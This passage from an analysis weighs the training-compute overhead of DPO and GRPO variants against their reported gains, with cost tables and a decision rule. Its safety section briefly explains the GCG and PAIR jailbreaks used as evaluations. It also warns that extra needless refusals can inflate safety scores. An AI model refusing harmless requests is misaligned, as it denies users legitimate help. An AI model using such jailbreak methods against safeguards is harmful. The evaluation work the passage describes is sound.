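DPO's share has stayed tiny. The final DPO run for the same model took 661 GPU-hours, less than 0.1% of the estimate for pretraining. So the old argument still works for a DPO variant at this scale, while it has weakened for reinforcement learning:

| Added to Olmo 3 32B Think | GPU-hours | Cost at $3 per GPU-hour |
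|---|---|---|
| A DPO variant that takes three times as long | 1,322 | $4,000 |
| A 6% overhead on reinforcement learning | 5,754 | $17,300 |

An overhead of 200% can therefore cost far less than one of 6%.

The argument doesn't apply to the many developers who download a pretrained model. They didn't pay for pretraining, so preference training may be most of what they spend on compute.

### "Safety is worth more than style"

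Refusing to help with a crime matters more than giving a slightly more pleasant answer, so a safety gain can justify a larger slowdown than a style gain can. Zhao and colleagues report safety gains for B-DPO, whose preparation added 0.4 hours to a 1.5-hour DPO run on one A800 GPU.

They tested three 7B models on StrongReject, a set of plainly harmful requests, and on the unsafe prompts from XSTest. They also used two jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safety training. GCG adds a string of text found by automatic search, and PAIR has another language model rewrite the request until a version works. The table shows the share of unsafe answers for DPO, then B-DPO.

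| Test | Qwen2-7B | Mistral-7B | Vicuna-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| StrongReject | 16.0% → 8.0% | 29.7% → 26.5% | 21.2% → 14.4% |
| XSTest, unsafe prompts | 18.5% → 15.5% | 21.0% → 17.5% | 18.0% → 12.5% |
| GCG | 6.5% → 1.4% | 34.8% → 18.2% | 9.5% → 9.1% |
| PAIR | 24% → 20% | 28% → 20% | 44% → 42% |

All twelve comparisons favour B-DPO. If the Qwen2 result on StrongReject is right, a service that receives 1,000 harmful requests a day would give 80 fewer unsafe answers each day. The slowdown costs $1.20 in GPU time, which is too little to matter, so the choice depends on whether the gain is real and whether it has side effects.

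The paper gives no error bars. StrongReject contains 313 prompts, so counting only sampling error, the gain is about three standard errors for Qwen2, two for Vicuna and less than one for Mistral. The PAIR test used 50 prompts, so its three improvements amount to two, four and one prompts. Zhao and colleagues chose the strength of their correction, $\alpha$, by trying five values on Qwen2 and picking the one with the best StrongReject score. The other two models are therefore fairer tests, and their StrongReject gains are smaller.

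These results could also hide an increase in needless refusals, since a model that refuses more requests of every kind will look safer on harmful ones. XSTest includes harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as questions about how to kill a computer process, to catch this problem, but Zhao and colleagues used only the unsafe prompts. B-DPO's scores on school maths and general helpfulness stayed close to DPO's, which is reassuring, but those scores don't measure needless refusals.

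Checking this with five runs of each method would take about 15 GPU-hours, or $46, if the mutual information is computed once. Evaluation would add to that, but a developer who cares enough about safety to adopt B-DPO should be willing to pay for it.

### The same argument in reinforcement learning

Researchers who refine reinforcement learning methods defend their overheads in much the same way. Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients*, propose DATC, a refinement of GRPO. DATC takes GRPO's single score for a response, $A$, and varies it from token to token:

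$$\tilde{A}_t = A\,w_t, \qquad w_t = T\,\text{softmax}_t\!\left(\frac{A\,d_t}{\tau}\right)$$

Here $d_t$ estimates how much the reward would rise if the policy made token $t$ more likely, and $T$ is the number of tokens. The weights $w_t$ average 1, so DATC moves learning between tokens without changing the total. The temperature $\tau$ limits how uneven the weights become, and they stayed between 0.25 and 4 in the main experiments. In one well-rated response, a model wrote "The Greek Empire, or more accurately, Ancient Greece", and DATC gave "accurately" a very high weight.

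DATC gets $d_t$ by running a backward pass through the frozen reward model, from its score to its input. DATC used only 5.7% to 9.1% more GPU time than GRPO, a far smaller increase than TI-DPO's extra backward pass reportedly caused. Most of the difference comes from the operation count. With a reward model as large as the policy, the pass takes about $2NT$ operations per response, or 14% of GRPO's $14NT$, and its share of the time is even smaller because generation is slow.

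The table gives win rates on two chat benchmarks. The DATC figures are means and standard deviations over three runs.

| Starting model | AlpacaEval, GRPO | AlpacaEval, DATC | Arena-Hard, GRPO | Arena-Hard, DATC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B-Base | 37.4 | 49.6 ± 1.1 | 28.5 | 39.3 ± 1.8 |
| Qwen3-14B-Instruct | 72.8 | 73.7 ± 1.6 | 73.6 | 74.9 ± 1.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Base | 9.7 | 12.6 ± 0.9 | 2.8 | 5.1 ± 0.5 |
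| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 21.6 | 27.1 ± 1.3 | 8.4 | 9.4 ± 0.6 |

DATC and GRPO both trained on 250 batches of responses. Giving GRPO the same GPU time as DATC would have allowed another 14 to 23 batches, which would be very unlikely to raise its score on Qwen3-14B-Base by 12 points. Seven human evaluators also compared answers from four methods on 120 prompts, and they preferred DATC's answer 65% of the time and GRPO's 17% of the time.

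On Qwen3-14B-Instruct, which had already been through alignment training, DATC's gains are smaller than the spread between its runs. Hu and colleagues give no spread for GRPO, and their AlpacaEval scores are not adjusted for length, although DATC's answers on this model were longer during training. A developer starting from a base model has good reason to try DATC, but for one starting from a strong chat model like this one, even a 6% slowdown may not be worthwhile.

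The size of the gain also depends on tuning. Changing the upper limit on the weights from 4 to 2 cut DATC's lead on AlpacaEval from 12.2 points to 4.1, so the comparison should include the time needed to search for good settings.

### A decision rule

To compare a slower variant fairly with plain DPO, both should get the same total GPU-hours, set by what the variant would use in a project, including tuning, preparation and failed runs. The variant is worth choosing if its best model beats DPO's best model on fresh prompts by more than the usual difference between repeated runs, and if that gain is worth the engineering time.

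If each run of the variant has a fractional overhead of $o$ over DPO, $n$ runs of it cost as much as $n(1+o)$ runs of DPO. The table shows the costs at $3 per GPU-hour for GANPO, which Jiang and colleagues describe as having minor computational overhead, and for TIS-DPO, the slowest variant covered here. The hours are unconfirmed estimates that GANPO adds 0.9 GPU-hours to a 17.3-hour DPO run for an 8B model, and that TIS-DPO adds 15 to a 7.5-hour run.

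| | GANPO | TIS-DPO, preparation repeated | TIS-DPO, preparation reused |
|---|---|---|---|
| One DPO run | $51.90 | $22.50 | $22.50 |
| Extra for one run of the variant | $2.70 | $45 | $45 |
| Twenty DPO runs | $1,038 | $450 | $450 |
| Extra for twenty runs of the variant | $54 | $900 | $45 |
| Additional DPO runs for the same money | 1 | 40 | 2 |

Giving DPO the same compute as GANPO barely changes the comparison, because one more DPO run in a sweep of 20 will rarely find a much better model. Matching compute matters more for TIS-DPO, because a developer could train three DPO models instead of one TIS-DPO model and keep the best. If runs varied as much as they did in the 20-method experiment on school maths, the best of three would beat the average by about 1.9 points. Expanding a sweep from 20 DPO runs to 60 would raise the expected best score by only about 1.0 point. TIS-DPO would still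 come out ahead in both comparisons if its real gain were 3 points, but not if it were 1 point.

The rule also applies to parts of a method. TI-DPO needs its extra backward pass only for the gradient-based part of its token weights, not for the bell-shaped curve. Yang and colleagues tested the curve alone, on what the scores suggest is their 3B model:

| Method | School maths (GSM8K) | Following instructions (IFEval) |
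|---|---|---|
| DPO | 79.0 | 78.0 |
| TI-DPO, curve only | 79.8 | 80.8 |
| TI-DPO, curve and gradients | 81.0 | 81.9 |

The curve alone gives 40% of the gain in maths and about 70% of the gain in following instructions. The backward pass adds roughly one point on each test, so the extra training time improves scores much less than TI-DPO's full lead over DPO suggests.

The version of InSPO with the best results is slower than the one with the published overhead. Averaging InSPO's loss with DPO's raised the length-adjusted gain on Llama-3-8B from nothing to 3.8 points, but the policy then has to process every response both with and without the competing answer. At UltraFeedback's typical lengths, that takes about 2.3 times as many operations as DPO, so the 22% overhead measured for standard InSPO doesn't apply to the version that gained 3.8 points.

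### Three developers

**A lab with one eight-GPU machine** is more likely to run short of time than money. Twenty DPO runs of 17.3 GPU-hours each take 43 hours on the machine, and GANPO adds just over two hours. Twenty of the shorter DPO runs take 19 hours. TIS-DPO adds 38 hours to that if the lab repeats the preparation for each run, or about two hours if it prepares once.

Engineering time can easily cost more than the extra GPU time. If an engineer costs $100 an hour, one eight-hour day costs as much as GANPO's additional GPU time for nearly 300 runs. GANPO's discriminators add settings to tune, and this kind of adversarial training has a reputation for instability. A variant already in the laboratory's training software is worth trying at a 20% overhead, but one that takes a week to get working has to improve results much more to be worthwhile, even if it runs as fast as DPO.

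Memory limits may rule out a slower method. DPO on a 32B model needs about 576 GB for weights, gradients and optimizer averages, out of the 640 GB on eight 80 GB GPUs. That leaves about 8 GB per GPU for activations and everything else. InSPO doubled the maximum input length from 2,048 to 4,096 tokens and used 15% to 20% more memory on 7B to 9B models, so it might not fit on these GPUs with a 32B model. The laboratory would then have to shorten its inputs, move data to slower memory or rent a second machine, and the published overhead would no longer apply.

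**A team serving a model to many users** has the best reason to accept slower training. Running eight GPUs all year costs about $210,000 at the same price. A 20-run TIS-DPO sweep adds at most $900, or 0.4% of that, and repeating the whole sweep every month would add about 5%. A small improvement that users notice could easily justify the expense.

This team should consider answer length before training time. If serving costs rise in proportion to the tokens generated, answers that are 21% longer would add about $44,000 a year, far more than any variant adds to the cost of training. The team also needs to test the new model on its own users' requests, since a higher AlpacaEval score may reflect a preference of the judge that those users don't share.

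**A developer training at very large scale** can nearly ignore a slower variant's overhead in one final DPO run, but not in the experiments before it. In the Olmo 3 project, the four final DPO runs used 1,947 GPU-hours, about 3% of all DPO compute. A variant that doubled the time of every run would have added roughly 65,000 GPU-hours, or $195,000. The developer could avoid most of that by comparing datasets with plain DPO and trying the variant only near the end, provided the best data for plain DPO is also good for the variant.

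Large developers often follow DPO with reinforcement learning, as in Olmo 3, and that later stage may erase a variant's advantage or produce the same improvement without it. They should therefore compare the models after the last stage of training. A full test would require running reinforcement learning twice, which would add 95,900 GPU-hours for the 32B Think model. A shorter run from each starting point, or a test on a smaller model, would be a more realistic way to check whether the gain lasts.
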